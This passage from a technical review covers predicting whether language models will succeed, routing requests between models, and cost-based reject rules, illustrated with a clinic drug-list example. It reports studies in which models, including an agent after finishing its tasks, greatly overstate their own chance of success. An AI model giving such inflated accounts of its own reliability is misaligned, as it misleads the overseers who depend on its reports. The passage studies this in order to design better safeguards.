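Each AMC problem has a difficulty score based on how students did in the contest. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted one probe to this score and another to the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The first probe's ranking of the problems correlated with the students' ranking at 0.83 to 0.87, while the second probe's correlation with the model's success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64. The activations seem to represent which problems people find hard more clearly than which ones the model will fail. Part of the gap may be noise, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five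 attempts per problem.

As reasoning effort rose, the correlation between the difficulty that the probe predicted for GPT-OSS-20B and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every level of effort, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did. This fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT. The length of the model's reasoning followed human difficulty more closely at high effort. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, including ones that it solves reliably.

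### Choosing a model with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the probes to route problems among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek model, and GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort. The router picks the option with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ(x) is the probe's estimate for option i on problem x, ĉᵢ is the option's average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The table shows results on the MATH test problems.

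| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect knowledge of every result | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The study's headline result is that the router, with λ near 0.1, matched the accuracy of high effort for about 70% less money. But using medium effort for every problem would save 71% and lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. Compared with that, the router with λ = 0.2 costs 12% less and is 0.3 points more accurate. The router's more distinctive result is an accuracy of 93.0%, which no single option reaches.

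On AIME 2025, the router matched the best option's accuracy of 93.3% at 37% lower cost, again on only 30 problems. Routing offered no improvement on GSM8K, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already among the cheapest options and as accurate as any.

This kind of router needs a probe for every candidate, so every candidate has to process every prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this adds minimal overhead. The larger obstacle is that companies that sell models through an interface do not usually expose the activations.

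### One small model reading for the others

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, avoid this obstacle by reading the activations of a different model. Their scout is Qwen3-4B, a small open model that processes the prompt without generating text. For each candidate model, one linear probe on the scout's activations predicts success and another predicts answer length.

The length of an answer affects its cost because services charge by the token, and reasoning models' answers vary widely in length. On LiveCodeBench, a single model's 90th-percentile answer was 11 to 121 times as long as its 10th-percentile answer. The router picks the candidate with the highest V·p̂ − ĉ, where V is the value of a correct answer in money, p̂ is the predicted chance of success and ĉ is the predicted cost. Suppose V is one cent, a cheap model has a 70% chance of success and costs 0.01 cents, and a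 strong one has a 90% chance and usually costs 0.1 cents. The router picks the strong model, which scores 0.80 against 0.69. If the scout predicts an unusually long answer that would cost 0.3 cents, the strong model's score falls to 0.60 and the request goes to the cheap one.

Milios and Pal tested five candidates on nine benchmarks: GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, each at two levels of effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.57 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, to 0.84 on APPS, a set of programming problems. It was higher on every benchmark than with a text-embedding model of the same size, for example 0.83 against 0.75 on LiveCodeBench.

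Predicting length cut spending by 9% to 33% on eight of the nine benchmarks, compared with a router that made the same success predictions but assumed each model's median length. Perfect knowledge of costs would have cut spending by 29% to 61% on those eight. On LiveCodeBench, the router reached 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at 49% of the cost of always calling it.

The scout can be small, since savings stopped growing at about two billion parameters. One pass of the 4B scout takes 19 to 28 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. With only 20 problems labelled with answer length, the length probe kept 51% to 81% of its savings on the five benchmarks tested.

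The method failed on BigCodeBench, a set of short programming tasks, where answer lengths vary so little that even perfect knowledge of them would save only about 10%. On CodeContests the possible savings were large, but neither the scout nor any rival method predicted the lengths well. Savings also depend on having a cheap model that solves a good share of the problems. When Milios and Pal removed low-effort GPT-OSS-20B from the pool, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 28% to 6.5%.

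The scout also doesn't help much when only accuracy matters. On seven benchmarks, the router's most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 points worse than the best single model. A service must also choose V before it sees the new requests. When Milios and Pal chose V on one set of problems to reach a target accuracy on another, they missed the target by 2 to 5 points on average. The success forecasts were weaker on an unfamiliar benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.67, but the length forecasts kept most of the savings there.

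### Why another model's activations work

If a model's activations held private information about whether it will succeed, a scout should be clearly worse at predicting its success than a probe on the model itself. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of seven to nine billion parameters, predicting each model's success from its own activations, from those of the other two, and from an embedding model. On complete test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

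One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so activations that predict one model's success mostly predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions of this kind, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did. This advantage grew in the later layers, as would be expected if it came from the model retrieving facts from memory. On mathematics there was still no advantage.

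The advantage is small, but it occurs on questions where one model would succeed and the other would fail. The router's choice affects accuracy only on these questions; on the rest, it affects only the cost. A probe on each candidate may therefore be worthwhile for questions of fact, while a scout should do as well for mathematics.

### Asking the model for a forecast

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an output to the model and trained it on the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. When the models were trained on trivia alone, their estimates still helped separate the mathematics, code and story-completion questions they could answer from those they could not, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The estimates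 rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, so they reflected more than the topic of the question.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its probability of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at identifying which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, though forecasts did improve with each successive Claude model.

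Newer models also overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested models' forecasts of their own success on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder benchmark, the models' success rates fell more than their forecasts did. Models can still be overconfident after doing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% of its attempts had succeeded.

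### Training a model to recognise its limits

Small models that run on a phone or laptop would benefit most from knowing when to ask for help. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models predict, before answering, whether another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Adding a report card to the prompt, with the model's most common grade on each of five datasets, raised prediction accuracy by up to 55 points, averaged across the datasets. Fine-tuning on past grades raised it by 52 points for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 7 points for one with eight billion, but did not help the smallest model, MobileLLM.

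These gains are less useful for routing than they look. If a weak model gets "bad" on nearly every contest problem, it can predict its grade correctly almost every time by always predicting "bad" for them. A report card of most common grades encourages this. The model learns which kind of request to pass on, but not how to choose between two similar requests. Ashley and colleagues note that the gains were largest where the grades were most concentrated, and they leave a test of a complete routing system to future work.

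In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a request and delegating it. They sampled five answers per question from Qwen and OLMo models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of the five answers was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

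They compared two ways of training on these labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct decision. In reinforcement learning, it writes a short rationale and a decision, and receives +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if not. Training can change what the model can solve, so they sampled new answers after training and judged the decisions against those.

Fine-tuning on bare labels often greatly reduced the models' performance. On average they kept only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept all of it, and usually made better decisions too. Yang and colleagues measure the decisions by macro F1, which averages the quality of the "solve" and "delegate" decisions and has a maximum of 1. In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised macro F1 from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89, depending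 on the model.

In a routing test with a much larger Qwen model as the backup, the 4B model alone got 69% of mathematics questions right and the backup alone got 86%. When the 4B model decided which questions to send to the backup, the two together got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number of questions were sent at random.

The definition of success makes these decisions more optimistic than a service might want. A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts, so the label will usually be "solve" even though a single attempt will probably fail. The model also returns a decision instead of a probability, so the clinic could not simply require a higher predicted chance of success for riskier requests.

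### Comparing the sources of prediction

The accuracy figures in this table come from different tasks and measures, so they show what each method can do but not which is best.

| Source | Access needed | Cost per request | Measured accuracy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor on the text | Graded results | From one embedding to many calls to a large model | AUROC 0.81–0.84 on familiar mixed benchmarks | Separate from the model |
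| Probe on the model itself | Graded results and activations | One prefill per candidate | AUROC about 0.85 on MATH for GPT-OSS-20B | Separate classifier, but it relies on the model's activations |
| Scout | Graded results and any small open model | One prefill of the scout | AUROC 0.57–0.84 on nine benchmarks | Separate from the candidates |
| Untrained forecast | Only the ability to send a prompt | A short reply | Overconfident, but mostly better than chance | None |
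| Trained self-assessment | Graded results and the right to retrain the model | About 150 tokens for a 4B model | Macro F1 0.75–0.89 in mathematics | The model decides, after training on outside grades |

Yang and colleagues compared two of these methods directly. On mathematics, a probe on the question scored 0.70 to 0.71 in macro F1, while a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.84 to 0.85. This does not prove that models have special insight into themselves, because the trained model writes a rationale before it decides, which gives it more computation than the probe. A second model trained in the same way on the first one's results might also do equally well.

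Some evidence suggests that the decisions are specific to the model. On 722 programming problems, they correlated modestly (0.22 to 0.32) with the model's own success rate, even after Yang and colleagues controlled for how often an unrelated model solved each problem.

### Should a model judge its own reliability?

A model that misses the allergy in the naval officer's notes will probably also miss the reason to doubt its list, because the gap in understanding that causes a mistake can also hide it. This is the main objection to self-assessment, and it is supported by evidence that untrained models are consistently overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* concludes that people should keep overseeing high-stakes decisions instead of trusting an agent's own estimate.

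A known bias in a model's self-estimates can be corrected. If a model's forecasts of 90% come true 60% of the time, software can replace 90% with 60%. But this requires graded results, and the main attraction of simply asking the model is that it doesn't need them. The correction also has to be redone for each model and type of task, since the bias varies so much between them, and it cannot improve a poor ranking of which requests are more likely to succeed.

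Another reply is that a probe is trained on graded results, so it can predict failure on a request even when the model's stated confidence would be high. This answers the objection that models are overconfident, but only partly answers the objection that they can't anticipate failures caused by details they miss. If nothing in the activations distinguishes notes with a hidden allergy from other notes, a probe on those activations can't tell them apart.

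The objection is therefore strong against untrained forecasts but much weaker against probes and trained self-assessment. When a mistake could injure someone, a separate predictor seems the better default, because a scout or an assessor loses little accuracy and its errors are less likely to coincide with the model's. That predictor can still use self-estimates as one of its inputs.

The grader also has to be independent of the models it grades. In the study by Ashley and colleagues, the judge was one of the eleven models tested, so it graded its own answers. They repeated the work with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and reached similar findings, but that model was also among the eleven. If the clinic used a language model to grade the drug lists, any interaction or allergy that the grader missed would be recorded as a success in the training data, and every predictor in the table would learn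 to predict success on such notes.

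## Turning a predicted probability into a decision

Even if the strong model has a 97% chance of getting the drug list right, whether the clinic should run it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and what else the clinic could do. The usual approach in decision theory is to assign a loss to every outcome and choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a model costs c to run, succeeds with probability p, and causes a loss L when its answer is wrong. The clinic always pays c, and it suffers the loss L in a share 1 − p of cases, so the expected cost is

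c + (1 − p)L.

The clinic works this out for each model, compares the results with the cost of asking a pharmacist or declining the request, and picks the option with the lowest cost. In this example, a wrong list costs $10, the cheap model costs $0.01 per request and the strong model $0.20. A pharmacist costs $2.00 and, for simplicity, is assumed never to make a mistake.

| Chance of success (cheap, strong) | Cheap model | Strong model | Pharmacist | Best choice |
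|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.995 | $0.11 | $0.25 | $2.00 | Cheap model |
| 0.90, 0.97 | $1.01 | $0.50 | $2.00 | Strong model |
| 0.40, 0.70 | $6.01 | $3.20 | $2.00 | Pharmacist |

In the top row, the strong model is only half a percentage point more likely to be right. At $10 per mistake, that difference is worth $0.05, but the strong model costs $0.19 more. It is worth using only when its chance of success is higher by more than 0.19/10, or 1.9 percentage points. Minimising the expected cost is the same as maximising p − c/L, so the λ in the routing score of Lugoloobi and colleagues corresponds to 1/L.

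If the three kinds of request are equally common, the best choices cost an average of $0.87 per request. Always using the strong model costs $1.32, so the predictions are worth up to $0.45 per request to the clinic. About 90% of that saving comes from sending the hardest notes to the pharmacist, and the rest comes from using the cheap model on the easiest ones.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose the same calculation for choosing between models, but add a price for waiting. They suggest that a minute's delay might cost a hospital $1. If the strong model takes a minute longer than the cheap one, its cost in the middle row rises from $0.50 to $1.50, and the cheap model becomes the best choice.

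### Chow's rule as the one-model case

With a single model and the option to reject, the rule becomes a threshold on p. If rejecting costs R, running the model is better when c + (1 − p)L < R, which means

p > 1 − (R − c)/L.

For the strong model and the pharmacist, the threshold is 1 − (2.00 − 0.20)/10 = 0.82. The clinic should run the strong model when its chance of success is above 82% and otherwise ask the pharmacist. If the pharmacist got 2% of lists wrong, R would be $2.20 and the threshold would fall to 0.80.

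Chow's rule is this threshold without the running cost. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a system that decides whether to reject a character after processing it, so rejecting does not avoid the running cost. If the clinic had already paid for the strong model's list, it should keep the list whenever p is above 1 − 2.00/10 = 0.80. The threshold is higher before the run because rejecting then also saves $0.20.

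Rejection is useful only if its penalty is lower than the expected penalty for guessing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that on a yes-or-no question where a mistake has a penalty of 1, the rejection penalty R has to be below 0.5, because random guesses are wrong half the time.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the system should reject a request if the expected loss over all possible mistakes exceeds R (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). Suppose the strong model has a 2% chance of leaving out a drug, which costs $5, and a 1% chance of listing the metformin that once nearly killed the patient, which costs $500. The expected loss is $0.10 + $5.00 = $5.10, so the notes should go to the pharmacist even though the model has a 97% chance of success. The clinic can't calculate this loss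 from the 97% alone, but it could partly compensate by using a larger L for notes that mention a dangerous reaction.

### When a wrong answer wastes only the run

Sometimes a wrong answer does no harm beyond the price of running the model. If a model writes a short program and the program fails its tests, nobody uses it. Let V be the value of a correct answer. Running the model is worthwhile when pV > c, or

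p > c/V.

If a correct program saves someone $1 of work, the cheap model is worth running when its chance of success is above 1%, and the strong model when its chance is above 20%. This is the earlier rule with L and R both equal to V, because a wrong answer and a refusal both leave the user without a correct program, which is worth V.

The cheap model breaks even at a threshold of 1%, far below 82%, because a hundred runs at that success rate cost $1 in total and produce, on average, one program worth $1. If someone has to check the answers, at $0.10 each, the threshold rises to 11%.

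This kind of reasoning would be a mistake when wrong answers do harm. Zellinger and Thomson criticise a score by Erol and colleagues that divides a model's price by its accuracy to estimate the cost of getting one correct answer through repeated attempts. On the hardest notes in the table, this score is $0.025 for the cheap model and $0.29 for the strong one, so it favours the cheap model, which would get 60% of the lists wrong. Zellinger and Thomson add that repeated attempts at the same request don't reliably produce a correct answer.

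*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) applied a 1% threshold to requests for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to convert dates, names and other data into a standard format. The assessor rejected 5,340 requests because it gave each less than a 1% chance of success, but GPT-3 had answered 226 of them (4.2%) correctly. If a run cost 1% of the value of a correct answer, running all 5,340 would have produced 226 correct answers for the value of about 53. Rejecting them would have saved money overall only if a run cost more than about 4% of the value of a correct answer.

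### What miscalibration does

Errors like this can make the clinic choose the wrong option. Suppose both estimates in the middle row of the table are too high, and the true chances of success are 0.70 for the cheap model and 0.80 for the strong one. The clinic runs the strong model because it expects a cost of $0.50, but the true expected cost is $0.20 + 0.20 × $10 = $2.20. The cheap model would have cost $3.01 and the pharmacist $2.00, so the pharmacist was the best choice.

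*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the extra cost of an inaccurate estimate in such two-way decisions. If the estimate and the true success rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the extra cost is L times the distance between the true rate and the threshold. Otherwise it is zero. Here it is $10 × |0.80 − 0.82| = $0.20 per request. If the true rate had been 0.85, the estimate would still have been 12 points too high, but the strong model would have been a better choice than the pharmacist, so the error would have added no cost. If the true rate had been 0.50, the extra cost would have been $3.20.

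A predictor's calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how much money it loses. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six pretrained models on 14 sets of texts. The usual measures of calibration error, including ECE, correlated very poorly with how much recalibration improved the decisions. The formula predicted the improvement well, explaining 88% of its variation for the best recalibration method.

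Recalibration replaces each estimate with the success rate observed on graded requests, which should be separate from those used to train the predictor. Isotonic regression, a standard method, fits a series of steps to the results so that the corrected probability never falls as the original estimate rises. If 75% of notes with an estimate of 0.90 succeeded but only 71% of the same number of notes with an estimate of 0.92 did, both groups get a corrected probability of 73%.

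In the hate-speech tests, isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. Zhou and colleagues also suggest it for their GPT-3 assessor, which ranked requests almost as well as GPT-3's own confidence (AUROC of 0.92 against 0.93) but gave probabilities that were less accurate than GPT-3's own.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating and then applying the cost threshold gives the best decisions possible from the estimates alone. But this method can't separate requests that have the same estimate. Suppose the strong model succeeds on 85% of notes with a certain estimate. Half of these are simple notes, on which it succeeds 98% of the time, and half contain a hidden allergy, on which it succeeds 72% of the time. The recalibrated estimate of 0.85 is correct on average, so the clinic runs the strong model on all of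 them, at an average cost of $1.70 per note. If the clinic could tell the two kinds apart, it would send the notes with a hidden allergy to the pharmacist, and the average cost across both kinds would fall to $1.20.

Such mixtures do the most damage when the average is close to the threshold. The remedy is a predictor that uses more information about the request, or separate corrections for different kinds of request. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) similarly proposed a separate threshold for each class of data, because Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Separate thresholds need more graded examples, because the clinic has to estimate each one from only part of the results.

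### Why good ranking is not enough

The expected-cost rule depends on the estimates' values, not just their order, so a predictor can rank requests perfectly and still lead to bad decisions. If the clinic's predictor halved every estimate, none would reach the strong model's threshold of 0.82 or the cheap model's threshold of 0.801, and every request would go to the pharmacist.

With only one model, the clinic can work around this. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. Hendrickx and colleagues say that an accurate ranking is often enough for a reject rule. The clinic could try different cut-offs on graded requests and keep the one with the lowest total cost. For the halved estimates, that cut-off would be about 0.41. The clinic would have to search again whenever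 a price or the loss changed, whereas with calibrated probabilities it would only have to put the new numbers into the formula.

Choosing between two models is harder, because the clinic has to compare estimates that may come from different predictors. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.96 for the cheap model and 0.99 for the strong one, giving expected costs of $0.41 and $0.30. If the cheap model's predictor is 3 points too optimistic, that model's expected cost appears to be $0.11, and the clinic sends it the request. This can happen even if both predictors rank requests perfectly.

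The relevant margin of 1.9 points is hard to meet. On familiar data, Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe assessor has an average calibration error within that margin, but the fine-tuned LLaMA does not.

### Who sets the loss

The company that runs the system usually chooses L, and its own losses may be only part of the harm. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid one. For medical diagnosis, they estimate it from malpractice suits. They assume one error per 100 diagnoses and one suit per 100,000, with two thirds of suits following a genuine error, so about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit. With an average payout of about $500,000, an error costs the organisation about $333.

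This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. In the top row of the table, where the models succeed 99% and 99.5% of the time, a loss of $333 makes the strong model the best choice, at about $1.87. If the clinic adds $100 to that loss for the harm to the patient, the strong model costs about $2.37 and the pharmacist becomes the better choice.

People outside the transaction can lose too, such as a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car. The operator may count that injury only if it has to pay for it, but from society's point of view, L should include everyone's losses. R should too, because declining a request may barely affect the operator while leaving a patient without a drug list. An operator that counts only its own losses can therefore reject too many requests or too few.

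Liability law can shift some of these losses back to the operator. Zhou and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that liability should depend on whether any available method, diligently applied, could have predicted the harm. If good predictors become inexpensive, an operator might be liable for running a model despite a low predicted probability of success, or for not using a predictor.

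The operator may also not know what is at stake. The same drug list could be for a prescription or for a student's exercise, and often only the user knows which. A service could ask, or assume the more serious use when it can't tell.

The best choice is often the same over a wide range of losses. When the true value of L is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best choice for many values of L. The result for the clinic is below.

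| Chance of success (cheap, strong) | Cheap model is best | Strong model is best | Pharmacist is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.995 | L below $38 | $38 to $360 | Above $360 |
| 0.90, 0.97 | L below $2.71 | $2.71 to $60 | Above $60 |
| 0.40, 0.70 | L below $0.63 | $0.63 to $6 | Above $6 |

For the middle row, the clinic's best choice is the same whether a mistake costs $10 or $50, but different if it costs $500.

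Zellinger and Thomson go further, concluding that companies automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available. On hard mathematics problems, they found that models that reason at length were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than a few cents. (They give the break-even point as $0.01 in one place and $0.20 in another, ignoring the cost of waiting.) This is a good argument against working hard to save fractions of a cent when mistakes are expensive. But their experiments compared only models and combinations of models, with no person to fall back on. In the clinic's example, most of the benefit of prediction comes from knowing when to call the pharmacist, and this benefit grows as mistakes become more expensive.

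### Fixing an error limit instead

Franc and colleagues point out that the cost rule is difficult to apply when mistakes and rejections have different units. A clinic, for example, would have to convert injuries into hours of a pharmacist's time. It can instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted requests, and accept as many requests as that limit allows. Pacchiardi and colleagues do this in PredictaBoard, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. If the pharmacist has time for only 50 lists a day, the clinic can fix the number of rejections and minimise the errors on the rest. Chow considered this alternative in 1957.

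Franc and colleagues prove that all these approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a request if its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. The approaches differ only in how they set the threshold.

But a limit on the average error rate can permit some very risky decisions. If the strong model has a 1% chance of failure on each of 90 requests and a 40% chance on each of another ten, the average is 4.9%, so a 5% limit lets the clinic accept all 100. Under the cost rule, the ten hard requests would go to the pharmacist, because the strong model would cost $4.20 on each of them. The clinic can avoid accepting such risky requests by applying the limit to each request's predicted chance of failure.

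An error limit implies a price for mistakes without stating it. If the clinic refuses to run the strong model whenever the chance of failure is above 1%, it acts as though a mistake costs (2.00 − 0.20)/0.01 = $180. A limit still has practical advantages. People who could never agree on the price of an injury may be able to agree on an acceptable error rate, and an inspector can check the rate by counting mistakes. A limit also stays the same when pharmacists become more expensive. Under the cost rule, doubling the pharmacist's price to $4.00 would expose patients to more risk by lowering the strong model's threshold from 0.82 to 0.62.

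The clinic can also combine the two by ruling out every option whose predicted chance of failure is above the limit and then choosing the remaining option with the lowest expected cost. With a limit of 2%, the notes in the middle row would go to the pharmacist, even though the strong model has the lower expected cost. The limit is only as reliable as the predictions, so some methods, such as conformal risk control, set the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

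## How routing between models works

The expected-cost rule requires the operator to assign a cost to every mistake, but most routers don't require this. They have a single setting, λ, that controls the tradeoff between success and cost. The operator adjusts λ until the accuracy and the bill both look acceptable.

### The routing score

The router first encodes the request as a list of numbers, such as an embedding or a set of activations. From these it predicts each model's chance of success, and it estimates what each model would cost. It then gives every model i the score

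sᵢ = (1 − λ) p̂ᵢ − λ c̃ᵢ

and sends the request to the model with the highest one. Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of success. The cost c̃ᵢ is rescaled so that the cheapest model in the pool has a cost of 0 and the most expensive has a cost of 1.

To estimate the cost of a request, a router mostly has to predict how long the answer will be. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, uses the median length of each model's past answers. Milios and Pal's length probe is a more precise alternative.

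The clinic's cheap model costs $0.01 and its strong model $0.20, so their rescaled costs are 0 and 1. The strong model gets the request when (1 − λ) times its advantage in predicted success is more than λ. For notes where the two models' predicted chances of success are 0.90 and 0.97, the strong model gets the request if λ is below 0.07/1.07, or about 0.065. The table shows the effect of raising λ, assuming that the clinic's three kinds of notes are equally common and that it never calls the pharmacist.

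| λ | Notes that go to the strong model | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | All | 88.8% | $0.200 |
| 0.005 to 0.065 | Middle and hardest | 88.7% | $0.137 |
| 0.065 to 0.23 | Hardest only | 86.3% | $0.073 |
| Above 0.23 | None | 76.3% | $0.010 |

Plotting accuracy against cost for every λ gives the router's cost-quality curve. The first step down the table loses almost no accuracy, because the strong model is barely more accurate on the easy notes. The last step saves about six cents per request but lowers accuracy by ten points.

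A router is useful only if its curve is higher than the one the clinic could get without predictions. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline that assigns requests to models at random, in the best proportions for the budget. For $0.073 per request, the clinic could send a random third of its notes to the strong model and get 80.5% right. The router gets 86.3% right for the same money.

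In this pool, where the costs differ by $0.19, λ also implies a price of 0.19 × (1 − λ)/λ dollars per mistake, so the earlier price of $10 corresponds to a λ of about 0.019. That price changes with the pool because the rescaling does. If the clinic added a $2.00 model and left λ alone, the price would rise to about $105 per mistake, and the router would start sending even the easy notes to the strong model. *LLM Router* and *RouterBench* use λ the opposite way, to multiply success, so a higher λ means spending more.

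*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves that a score of this form gives the highest expected quality for any average budget, provided that the estimates are right. If the clinic's budget is exactly $0.10 per request, which falls between two rows of the table, the best policy is to set λ at 0.065, where the two models tie on the middle notes, and send a random 42% of those notes to the strong model.

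### What routers learn from

Most of the differences between routers are in how they estimate p̂, or what they predict instead of it.

| Design | What it learns from | What it estimates | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Graded answers to past requests | Each model's average result on the most similar requests | Its graded answers to the same requests |
| One classifier per model | Graded answers | Each model's chance of success | Graded answers and one more classifier |
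| Preference-based | Votes between two answers | The chance that the stronger model's answer wins | Sometimes nothing |
| Expected reward | Automatic scores for repeated answers | Each model's average score | Scored answers and one more predictor |
| Cascade | Answers to the current request | Whether to keep the answer | A check that works on its answers |

A nearest-neighbour router hardly needs training. It finds the k past requests whose embeddings are most similar to the new request's and averages each model's results on them. If the cheap model succeeded on 18 of the 20 most similar requests, its estimated chance of success on the new one is 0.9.

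Hu and colleagues tested such a router, and another based on a small neural network, on 405,467 recorded results from eleven models. Both routers matched the best single models at a similar or lower cost, but neither clearly beat random mixing. They did better than random mixing on two sets of questions, equally well on two and worse on two. They did much better on 800 queries from an AI search company, where some of the available models could search the web. The routers learned to recognise time-sensitive queries, for example by the "2024" in them, and sent those to the models with web access. The advantage of web access on such queries is much easier to predict than which of two similar models will get a science question wrong.

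Open-ended chat has no answer key, so graded answers are scarce. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. On average, each pair of models met in fewer than 0.1% of these contests, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers and treated the top two as strong and the third as weak. Their routers estimate the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given request, and choose the strong model if this probability reaches a threshold.

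In the main test, the routers chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much per token. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the best router closed half the quality gap while sending 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4. Random routing had to send 49% to do the same. Ong and colleagues report this as a 3.66-fold cost saving at 95% of GPT-4's quality. That figure is 49 divided by 13.4, so it measures the saving over random routing, not over using GPT-4 for everything. The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because Mixtral alone reaches about 89%, judging by the scores.

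Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes performed close to random on school mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. With about 1,500 MMLU questions added, less than 2% of the training data, the best router could recover half the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 on MMLU by sending 35% of questions to GPT-4 instead of 45%. This suggests that a modest number of the clinic's own graded notes could make a general router much more useful to it.

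The same routers also worked, without retraining, on two pairs of models that were not in the training data, probably because they had learned which requests benefit from a stronger model in general. However, the clinic can't use a preference router to decide when to call the pharmacist. If the strong model's list has a 60% chance of being better, both lists could still be right, or both could be dangerous.

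### Predicting a reward

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, March 2026) also deals with requests that have no answer key, but it makes a separate estimate for each model. The researchers use a reward model, a program that developers train on human preferences to score an answer to a given prompt. They tested whether they could predict the average score of a model's answers to a prompt before that model had written any.

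They took 4,000 prompts, divided equally between chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. Five open models from the Llama and Gemma families each answered every prompt 32 times, and the reward model scored the answers. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear predictor to half of the prompts by minimising

Σᵢ (θ · v(xᵢ) − r̄ᵢ)² + β‖θ‖²,

where v(xᵢ) is an embedding of prompt i, r̄ᵢ is the average score of the 32 answers, and the last term penalises large weights.

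With one reward model, these predictors explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in average scores on new prompts. Some of that came from telling categories apart, and within categories they explained 19% to 50%. Results were weaker with two other reward models, and in a few categories the predictions were less accurate than always predicting the category's average.

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so training constrains only the difference between two scores. A reward model that added five points to every answer about chemistry would do equally well in training. This offset doesn't affect routing, because routing compares models on the same prompt and the five points cancel out, but it would distort a reject rule, which compares a single estimate with a fixed threshold.

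The router picks the model with the highest predicted reward minus λ times its cost, which the researchers assume is proportional to the model's size. It did about as well as Zooter, an earlier router trained on all the models' scores together, and better than using one model for every prompt. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and picked the best model for that category.

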